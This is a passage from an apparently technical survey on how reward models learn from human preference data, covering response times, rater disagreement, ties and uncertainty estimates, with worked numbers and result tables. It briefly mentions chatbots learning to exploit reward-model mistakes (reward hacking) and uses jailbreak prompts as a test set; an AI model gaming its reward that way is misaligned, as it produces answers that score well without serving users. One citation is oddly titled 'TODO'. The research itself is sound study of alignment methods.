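These methods treat the drift as the difference in reward between the two answers. Suppose a rater has a drift of 1 and thresholds of +1 and −1. She chooses A 88% of the time, so if A counts as +1 and B as −1, her average choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Her average decision time is also 0.76, so the ratio of average choice to average time is 1, which equals the drift. With thresholds of +a and −a, the ratio is the drift divided by a. A more careful rater has a larger a, so her preferences seem weaker on every pair. This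 doesn't change how she ranks the answers, but it matters when a developer pools her data with other people's.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out how much information a choice provides with and without its response time. The last column below follows from their formulas, for a rater with a known threshold of 1.

| Drift | Chooses A | Average time | Choices without times that are worth 100 with times |
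|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 103 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 181 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | about 680 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | about 3,400 |

Response times help most when preferences are strong and answers are quick. Raters with drifts of 2 and 3 both choose A almost every time, so telling them apart without times would take roughly 650 choices from each. Their average times differ by almost a third, so about 50 timed choices from each would be enough. For the torn rater from the medicine question, whose drift is 0.2, the times add almost nothing. A hesitant answer therefore gives these methods little information beyond the choice.

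### Finding one person's favourite option

Li and colleagues studied a *bandit* problem, in which a program has to find the best of several options within a limited budget. Here the budget is a person's time, and the program chooses which pairs of options to show them. It models the person's reward from each option as a weighted sum of the option's features. After each round of questions, it divides the sum of the choices on each pair by the total time. It then fits the feature weights to these ratios by linear regression and drops the options with the lowest estimated rewards, until only one remains.

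A program that learns only from choices could instead concentrate on close pairs, where the answers are less predictable and so more informative. But people take longest over close pairs, which uses up the time budget, and it isn't known in advance which pairs are close.

The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three data sets of real choices and response times, then tested the method on answers simulated from those models. On all three data sets, the program picked the wrong option less often when it used times as well as choices. In these simulations, though, an answer could be slow only because of a weak drift, a high threshold, a fixed delay or chance, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform with raters who are slow because they lack a fact or have a long text to read.

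### Training on one answer per pair

In most rating projects, one person rarely judges the same pair many times, so there are no averages to divide. Dividing each choice by its own time doesn't work, because very quick answers produce huge ratios. The ratios would average 0.36 instead of 0.2 for the torn rater, and 2.9 instead of 2 for a rater with a drift of 2.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this problem by training the model to minimise

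t × g² / 2 − z × g

averaged over all the answers. Here z is the choice, t is the time it took, and g is the model's estimate of the ratio. For a single answer, the formula is lowest when g = z/t. For many answers to similar pairs, its average is lowest when g equals the average choice divided by the average time, as it should.

They tested this on recorded decisions between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. For each person, they trained a model on 100 choices and their response times, then predicted 40 other choices. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, less often than those of a model trained only on choices. People also appeared more patient when the model included response times.

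Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss for reward models that may be large neural networks. It is the average of

(z − (t − t̂) × r₀ − r × t̂)²

where t̂ is an estimate of the average time for the pair, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, and r is the final estimate. The developer first trains an ordinary reward model on choices to obtain r₀. The next step is to estimate t̂, either with a separate model or by putting r₀ into the drift-diffusion formula. Finally, the developer trains r to make the loss as small as possible.

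The middle term reduces the effect of errors in t̂ on the reward estimate. If the true reward difference is 1, the average time is 0.76 and t̂ is 10% too high, a simpler loss, (z − r × t̂)², would give an estimate of 0.91. With the middle term and an r₀ of 0.9, the estimate is 0.99. This property, called Neyman orthogonality, means that small errors in the early estimates hardly affect the final one.

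Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image task, training with the new loss consistently beat training on choices alone.

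But the loss is robust only to errors in estimating the average time, not to a mistake about what that time measures. The rater with two long texts has a drift of 1 and spends 0.23 units of time finding the sentence that differs. If nobody subtracts those 0.23 units, her ratio is 0.76/0.99, or 0.77, instead of 1. A more accurate estimate of her average time would not correct this, because the average includes the search.

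### Comparing times only within groups

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that, within a group of similar comparisons, a faster choice reflects a stronger preference. It doesn't need a formula that converts response time into strength of preference.

The developer first sorts the comparisons into groups, for example by rater, because some people are always quick. Within each group, the developer ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy entry at the bottom, with a score gap fixed at zero. The reward model then learns to reproduce these rankings. Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the model's score gaps in favour of the chosen answers are s₁ for the faster one and s₂ for the slower one. The probability of the correct ranking is

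e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, this probability is 42%. If the two gaps are swapped, it is 17%, so training pushes the model towards a larger gap for the faster choice. The 1 in each denominator comes from the dummy entry, which penalises the model for scoring the rejected answer above the chosen one. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

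The researchers first tested the method on simulated choices. Each of 100 runs had 50 training comparisons, divided among five groups that worked at different speeds. The table shows how often the trained model correctly predicted new choices.

| How the simulation produced times | Choices only | ResponseRank | Same method without groups | Same method with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly from strength of preference | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
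| From strength, with random noise | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| From a drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

Across these settings, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the Bradley-Terry model. The gain was smallest with drift-diffusion times, at 1.4 percentage points. Ranking all five groups together, which ignores their differences in speed, made the predictions 6.4 points worse than using choices alone.

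Kaufmann and colleagues then used real response times from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers. Four people from a pool of 227 rated each pair. The researchers grouped the comparisons by rater and text length, ranked them two at a time, and trained reward models from a language model with eight billion parameters. They also tried other signs of a strong preference. The scores below are from RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

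| Sign of a strong preference | Score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Short response time | 47.2% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |
| The rater called the preference "clear" rather than "slight" | 53.2% |
| The four raters agreed | 55.6% |

The real times were no more useful than random numbers, and adding them made the reward model worse than one trained on choices alone. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rating form was the problem. Besides choosing an answer, raters had to say how strong their preference was, judge several qualities separately and justify their judgments. The recorded time covers all of this, so a rater who decided at once and then wrote a careful explanation would look hesitant. Timing the choice separately would test this explanation.

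Agreement among the raters worked best, but it measures disagreement between people instead of hesitation within one person. With agreement scores, the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary one, but each score relies on four ratings, so a project that normally collects one rating per pair would need 2.8 times as many ratings. The researchers also left out ties, which made up 26% of the ratings and probably included many of the most hesitant judgments.

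### Opposed camps and shared indifference

The Bradley-Terry model gives two answers equal scores when the vote is even, whether the raters disagree or none of them has much of a preference. Response times can separate the two cases. Suppose half the raters of the medicine question put candour first, with a drift of +2, and half put caution first, with a drift of −2. Their votes split fifty-fifty, and their average decision time is 0.48. If all the raters have drifts near zero, their votes also split fifty-fifty, but their average time is about 1. If everyone has the same threshold, about two dozen timed answers in each case would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

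This works even if the raters are anonymous and each answers only once. If the developer can reach the same people again, repeating the question would also work, since raters with a drift of +2 or −2 would repeat their choice 96% of the time and indifferent raters 50%. Comparing average times is less reliable if thresholds differ. Indifferent raters who decide on little evidence, with a threshold of 0.69, would take 0.48 on average, the same as the two camps. Only the spread of their times would differ, with a standard deviation of 0.39 compared with 0.32 for the two camps.

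*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times from such mixed groups to estimate their *average* drift. That average is zero for both the two camps and the indifferent raters, so a developer who wants to know which kind of group produced an even vote would still have to look at the times themselves.

The method is more useful when a large group has a mild preference and a smaller group has a strong one. Suppose 60% of raters have a drift of +1 and 40% have a drift of −2. About 54% of the votes go to answer A, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks A higher. The average drift is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which favours B. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives +0.11 for this mixed group, which still favours A.

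The paper's solution is to multiply each choice by a weight that depends on how long it took. The researchers derived the only smooth weighting for which the average comes out equal to the drift, whatever a rater's drift is. These are the weights for a threshold of 1:

| Decision time | Weight of the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

An answer that takes two units of time counts about 1/800 as much as one that takes a quarter of a unit. The torn rater takes longer than two units in about 10% of comparisons, and those answers barely count.

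Giving quick choices more weight makes sense if the aim is to maximize people's average satisfaction and if speed shows how much each person cares. The second condition is doubtful for raters of AI answers. A pharmacist may choose quickly because she knows the facts, and another rater may choose quickly because he considers only safety. Both would have more influence on the result than a slower rater who sees a good case for each answer.

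In simulations, the error of the Bradley-Terry model stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the new method kept falling. The researchers also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between money today and money later. They represented preferences as an arrow whose direction depends on how much weight people give to the amount and the delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the new estimate was about 4 degrees away from the participants' average preference, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for the Bradley-Terry model. Both estimates were close. The researchers calculated the average from each person's choices alone, so it did not favor the method that uses response times.

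The method uses response times to estimate a single threshold shared by all raters. If their thresholds differ, the estimate moves towards the lowest among them as the data grow, so a few hasty raters could set the scale for everyone. The paper recommends estimating a separate threshold for each type of task or pool of raters where the developer has recorded the type or pool.

### Adapting to a new rater

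In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) consider a reward model that must predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without further training. They prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the neural network behind most language models, can't do this correctly for every person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Choices barely distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one, and the simplified network can apply only a fixed linear correction.

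Sun and colleagues conclude that choices contain too little information, but the proof depends on their simplified network. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, in which case fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to enough of the person's choices would recover the weights, apart from their overall scale.

They replaced each choice with the average choice divided by the average response time. Averaging over several people who are assumed to share the same preferences makes huge ratios from single quick answers less of a problem. They trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on simulated data and on real choices that 42 people made between gambles. Each gamble gave one of two foods at random. The food gamble results below are for 16 example choices.

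| People whose choices the model predicted | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, different from those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food gambles, similar to those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food gambles, treated as a new type | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The 7.4-point gain for the new type of person is some of the clearest evidence that real response times can improve predictions. With only four example choices, the gain was 2.4 points. The researchers formed the new "type" by grouping a small set of participants together, so its members may not have had the same preferences. Judging two foods also takes far less reading than judging two AI answers, and it requires no specialist knowledge.

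### One score for different kinds of hesitation

The torn rater and the uninformed rater both have a drift of 0.2, so every method based on the ratio gives their comparisons the same small reward difference. ResponseRank would also tend to place both comparisons near the bottom of their groups. A difference of 0.2 fairly summarises how far the torn rater leans towards A, but the uninformed rater's true difference might be +2 or −2 if he learned whether stopping the medicine is dangerous.

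None of these methods uses information about a rater's knowledge or values, and none of the experiments above varied either one. The methods make some allowance for reading time, distraction and differences between people.

| Method | Differences between raters | Reading time | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Studies one person at a time | Subtracts a fixed delay for each person | Proposes eye-tracking for future work |
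| Sawarni and colleagues | Assumes that all raters share one reward function | Treats the delay as known | Cuts off very long times in some proofs |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Ranks each rater's comparisons separately | Groups texts by length | Uses only the order of the times |
| *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* | Allows different drifts but one threshold | Estimates one delay for everyone | Gives very slow answers almost no weight |
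| Sun and colleagues | Averages over people with the same preferences | Includes no delay | Averages over several people |

Suppose a rater would average 10 seconds over 20 similar comparisons, but a four-minute phone call interrupts one of them. Her average rises to 22 seconds, and a method that divides choices by time would cut the estimated reward difference by more than half. In ResponseRank, by contrast, the interrupted comparison would fall to the bottom of its group and the others would keep their order.

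Reading time is harder to remove when it varies from one pair to the next. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* suggests adding a feature to the drift formula to account for longer answers. But an added term pushes the drift towards A or B, whereas a hard-to-follow text should weaken the drift whichever answer the rater favours. Grouping texts by length, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but it still treats a long text with an obvious difference the same as an equally long one where the difference is hidden in a single sentence.

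MultiPref could be used to test directly for the other two causes, missing knowledge and value conflict. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers rated each pair. A researcher could check whether the experts were faster, relative to the crowdworkers, on technical questions than on everyday ones. If so, missing knowledge probably slowed the crowdworkers. Raters also marked separately which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful. If the same rater took longer when these two judgments favoured different answers, even among preferences she called "slight", a value conflict would be a plausible cause. The recorded times include time spent on the rest of the form, so a clear result would probably require new data in which raters make their choice before they see the other questions.

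## What a reward model learns when the causes are mixed

Suppose a fifth of the raters who judge the medicine question are experts, who know that stopping suddenly is harmless and choose the frank answer, A, 90% of the time. The other 80% of raters don't know this and guess. A then wins 58% of comparisons (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%), which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a score gap of 0.32. With the experts alone, the gap would be 2.20.

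More labels from the same mix of people only make the estimate of 0.32 more precise. Adding labels from lay raters alone makes the estimate worse, because the estimated gap shrinks to 0.16 if the experts' share falls to 10%. A developer who knew that exactly 20% of raters were experts and that the rest guessed could calculate the experts' 90%, but about 68 mixed labels would be needed to provide as much information as one label from a known expert.

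The small gap carries over to the chatbot. Developers usually reward it for high scores and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, it would give A 66% of the time after training on the mixed labels and 99% after training on the experts' labels.

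Guessing shrinks only the reward gaps that depend on knowledge, so a developer cannot correct for it just by using a smaller β. Suppose all raters can judge tone, and 75% of them prefer the warmer of two equally accurate answers. Warmth then adds 1.10 points and accuracy only 0.32, so if the reward model sums the two, a warm but wrong answer scores 0.78 higher than a cool but correct one. With the experts' labels for accuracy, the correct answer would score 1.10 higher.

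Lay raters may share a misconception instead of guessing. If 70% of them wrongly believe that stopping is dangerous and choose B, A's share falls to 42% and the gap becomes −0.32. The reward model then scores B, the answer that the experts reject, above A.

### Two strong reasons behind a small gap

The torn rater from the medicine question chooses A 60% of the time. If every rater were like her, the reward model would learn a reward gap of about 0.4, close to the gap it learns from the experts and guessers. Replacing these raters with pharmacists who are torn in the same way would not change the gap, because the raters already know the relevant facts.

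On the same scale, her belief in frankness adds 4 points to A and her belief in caution adds 3.6 points to B. Suppose the chatbot could also write an answer C that explains how to stop as frankly as A does and protects the user as well as B does. She would prefer C to A by 3.6 points and to B by 4. A developer could predict this from the two separate scores, but not from their difference of 0.4. The reward model might still learn both scores from other comparisons, if some pairs differ only in frankness and others only in safety.

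### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined which kinds of disagreement reach reward models in practice. They used two collections of AI answers, mostly to requests from real users. Kaufmann and colleagues later tested ResponseRank on the first, MultiPref. For 12,000 pairs of answers in the second, HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

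A pair counts as contested here if raters favoured different answers, unless all the ratings were ties or slight preferences. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

The researchers then read 100 contested pairs from each collection and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of the researchers sorted another 50 pairs from each collection and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

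| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request that each answer reads differently | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
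| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes by raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* relies on this finding to argue for preserving disagreement.

The categories describe the answers, though, so they only partly correspond to the causes of hesitation. Mistakes in an answer come closest to missing knowledge, because raters may fail to detect them, as Zhang and colleagues note. But two raters can notice the same mistake and differ over how much it matters. Differences over length may reflect taste, or they may reflect task difficulty if some raters didn't read the longer answer to the end. The words that PreferRead's raters skipped were mostly near the end.

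The medicine question is most like the pairs in which one answer complies and the other refuses, which made up only about one in twenty contested pairs. Conflicts between candour and safety may therefore be a small part of ordinary rating data, though a medical advice project would probably contain more. The researchers did not ask the raters whether they had felt torn.

### How reward models and AI judges score contested answers

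If raters are split, a reward model should ideally give the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from an eight-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each collection. One was trained on combined ratings to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Its predictions for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. The average difference was 1.22 for contested pairs and 1.34 for the most strongly contested ones, so the model scored the pairs that divided raters most sharply more like agreed wins than like ties.

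Larger, ready-made reward models also strongly favoured one answer. One with 27 billion parameters gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, and 76% when most raters saw a tie. These averages can't fall below 50% because they always refer to the higher-scored answer, but 76% is still far from the 50% that would indicate a tie.

Developers often train on the majority's choice for each pair. Training on every rater's choice instead made the Bradley-Terry model less confident on agreed pairs as well as on ties, and didn't help it find contested pairs. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than an uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5. When they used a small score gap as the sign of a contested pair, the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49,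 slightly worse than guessing, whether they had learned from majority choices or from every rater's choice.

Many developers also use language models as judges to compare answers in place of people. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often when people disagreed about a pair of answers as when they agreed. In disputed pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When both answers refused, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that simply said it couldn't help won 22%. A chatbot that follows a consistent policy of brief refusals would therefore score poorly even where many people approve of that policy.

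Unclear requests produced a similar bias. A judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of the request, but only 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A developer who replaces raters with such a judge removes the hesitation without resolving its causes.

### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what goes wrong when a reward model averages over *hidden context*, the paper's term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the model's input. Hidden context includes who the rater is, which goal the rater had in mind, and random error.

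In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by one point for each of the richer 80% and raises it by ten points for each of the other 20%. The average benefit rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but answers with the information lose 80% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores them 1.39 lower than answers without it.

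Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others in the pool. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden variation follows the same distribution for every answer. That guarantee doesn't cover raters who can judge some answers much better than others, such as the guessers in the medicine example. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Raters can also gain influence over the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in elections that use it.

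Their remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts an average, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and the probability that A wins is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ again turns a number into a probability using the normal curve. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large σ.

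To test this, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of its pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model wasn't given the criterion used for each pair. In the version with μ and σ, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half, 77% on the harmlessness half, and 53% on both together. The lower share on the combined data showed that the method had detected missing information.

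They then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A cautious developer can rank answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range, which moves answers with a wide range down the ranking.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
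| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| μ and σ, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| μ and σ, ranked by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible range, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Flexible range, ranked by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range helped only when the range was used cautiously. When ranked by average, both new models did worse than the ordinary one. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

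The method is no better than the ordinary one at separating conflict from ignorance. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both competing goals and noisy judgments as hidden context. Raters who guess about the danger of a medicine can produce the same spread of scores as raters who disagree about candour, or raters who are torn and waver. Caution may also be the wrong response to ignorance. Suppose an accurate, technical answer has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 because lay raters can't judge it, while a vague answer has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their 1st percentiles are −1.33 and −0.27, so ranking by that percentile favours the vague answer.

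The formula also has the ratio problem that Keele and Park found in models of survey answers. For a single pair, the prediction depends only on the ratio of the average difference to the combined spread, so a difference of 0.2 with a spread of 1 gives the same 58% as a difference of 2 with a spread of 10. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the method on their own data, it picked the preferred answer in only 53% of MultiPref pairs and 57% of HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 66% and 68% for Bradley-Terry models. Its AUROC for finding contested pairs was 0.55 in MultiPref and 0.57 in HelpSteer2.

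They improved on this by using the strength of each preference. Their model predicts a range for the difference between two answers. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split evenly between the two answers. This model was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models and identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.62 in MultiPref and 0.58 in HelpSteer2. Another model, which predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores, reached 0.65 in HelpSteer2.

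The scores are modest, but they show that graded ratings from several people help to distinguish cases where raters agree that the choice is close from cases where they strongly disagree. The developer would still have to find out what the disagreement is about.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Researchers divide a model's uncertainty into an *epistemic* part, which more data would reduce, and an *aleatoric* part, which remains however much data they collect. These terms describe how well the data determine the model's predictions, not what the rater knows about the world, so the two parts don't correspond to missing knowledge and value conflict in the rater.

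*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, describes the usual way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The total variance is the variance between the predictions of plausible models, which is epistemic, plus the average variance within each prediction, which is aleatoric. Suppose two equally plausible reward models both predict that A wins half the time. The total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead predicts 90% and the other 10%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic.

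With plenty of labels from the experts and guessers, every well-trained reward model would predict that A wins 58% of the time. The models would agree, so almost all the uncertainty would count as irreducible, even though telling the guessers one fact would reduce it. The reverse mistake can happen with a value conflict on a topic that few raters have judged. The models might disagree widely, and the uncertainty would count as reducible. More labels would show how often people choose A but wouldn't resolve the conflict that makes them hesitate.

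The division also depends on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* points out that the ordinary Bradley-Terry approach puts all the irreducible randomness in the choice and none in the reward. Other researchers treat the reward itself as random. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) measures aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of scores that one model predicts, and epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among several models. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which concerns models that check each step of a solution, derives aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted probability alone and finds that this measure complements disagreement among models. Both approaches would classify the 58% vote as mostly irreducible.

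Reward models can disagree widely for reasons that have little to do with people. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models independently and compared their scores for the same answers. The median variance was above 3.81 on every data set, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of this variance may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its preferences. The gaps between chosen and rejected answers also varied. The paper describes the spread as genuine disagreement about preferences, but it measured disagreement among trained models and did not ask the raters again.

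A developer could save money on labels if epistemic uncertainty showed which pairs were worth sending to raters. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tried selecting pairs this way with real human judgments of summaries and found no significant improvement. On synthetic data, the estimated uncertainty predicted the model's errors moderately well. *RewardUQ* later compared four methods and found that none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and some methods did much better with one already trained to predict preferences. *RewardUQ* tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

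### Lowering the score of uncertain answers

Chatbots can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, producing answers that score highly without being good. Many researchers therefore lower the score of any answer about which several reward models disagree. Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of doing so are versions of one formula:

adjusted score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each model's score, and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the average minus variance/(2β).

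Suppose eight models give an answer 2 points and two give it −1, for an average of 1.4. With β at 0.25, the full formula gives −0.60, while the normal-curve version gives −1.80, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues, who offer a derivation but no experiment, warn about this failure. They still recommend the normal-curve version as a default because a handful of models provides too little data for anything finer.

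These rules protect against gaps in the training data, but they don't correct for raters who lack knowledge, so none of them would distinguish the experts from the guessers. Ten models trained on enough of the same labels would all learn a difference near 0.32, and the adjustment would barely change it.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also uses variation among raters, giving less weight to a reward when either the models or the raters disagree. When Singha added random noise of 10% to 30% to the ratings, the trained system still committed almost no safety violations, while violations by the comparison systems rose almost in proportion to the noise. Random noise imitates careless guessing fairly well, but in a value conflict the variation shows that two considerations matter, and giving the reward less weight makes the system less responsive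 to both.

### Ties and discarded pairs

Ties are common in preference data. According to *TODO* (2024), they make up 29.4% of the human judgments in one collection from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, which an AI model scored. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties on Chatbot Arena were most common between chatbots of similar quality, and that the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the winner's margin. Dropping ties makes the remaining differences look clearer than they are.

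People also disagree about what counts as a tie. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that agreement on whether a pair was tied was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.07. When the analysis merged ties with one of the two winning options, kappa was about 0.25. A tie therefore partly reflects how large a difference the rater needs to see before choosing.

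Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, measured the effect of ties on trained language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO has no place for ties, so the researchers replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with older ones that include them. In one of these,

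P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−gap))

P(B over A) has the same form with the sign of the gap reversed, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If the gap is zero, each answer wins 25% of the time and half the comparisons are ties. If the gap is 2.20, A wins 75%, B wins 4%, and 21% are ties. The statisticians who developed the formula assumed that judges can't perceive small differences, an assumption that fits a close call better than a value conflict.

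When Chen and colleagues added near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO and labelled one answer in each as the winner, the models became worse at translation and summarisation. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used the new formulas, performance didn't drop in this way, and the models stayed closer to their original behaviour. But human raters didn't identify these ties. The researchers chose translation pairs with almost equal scores on an automatic quality measure, and summary pairs to which an earlier model gave similar rewards. The experiment therefore tested close calls, but not hesitation from torn or uninformed raters.

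*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) used language models to label ties in HH-RLHF and to judge the results. When a Llama model labelled the ties and a Qwen model judged, training that allowed for ties beat ordinary DPO whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. When the models swapped roles, it did slightly worse than DPO. The researchers suspect that Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties. The benefit depends on what the labels mean, which is a reason not to give raters a single button for all kinds of hesitation.

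Some developers discard uncertain pairs. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models, who dropped pairs with similar answers before DPO, and Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that this helps ordinary DPO. But if a developer used the vote to judge similarity, the filter would also drop the medicine question, with its 58% vote, even though the experts strongly prefer one answer. Like filtering out inconsistent raters, it would remove the questions on which people see a real trade-off.

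Filtering is easier to justify in a test than in training. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test scored by an AI judge, by how much people would probably disagree about the answers. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 drew both a complying answer and a refusal, and the judge favoured compliance every time. Another eight were unclear requests, and in six of those a chatbot asked for clarification and lost five times. Removing such prompts keeps a test of general ability from penalising one defensible policy, but a developer would still need some way to decide which policy the chatbot should follow.

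### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Change to the rating project | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | State the fact, let raters look it up, or ask an expert | The informed raters' choices |
| Task difficulty | Shorten or split the task, and highlight what differs | Choices made on the easier version |
| Value conflict | Ask about each value separately, or state which comes first | Separate scores, the stated rule, or the full split |
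| Close call | None | The tie |

In the original example, where the cause is missing knowledge, a briefing that taught half of the guessers to choose as the experts do would raise A's share from 58% to 74% and the score gap from 0.32 to 1.05. If half of the guessers instead pressed "I don't know" and the developer dropped those answers, the share would be 63% and the gap 0.55. If all of them did so, the gap would be 2.20, but the developer would lose four labels in five. The "I don't know" option works only if people know that they are guessing, and it would not remove a shared misconception.

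Developers can sometimes choose comparisons in which beliefs matter less. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, a person's expectations about the future cancel out when two paths end in the same place. In their simulations, choosing such pairs sped up learning what the person wanted. A developer could show raters two conversations that both end with the user safely off the medicine, one after frank instructions and one after a doctor's visit. Their choice would then depend more on how much they value frankness and less on what they believe about the danger.

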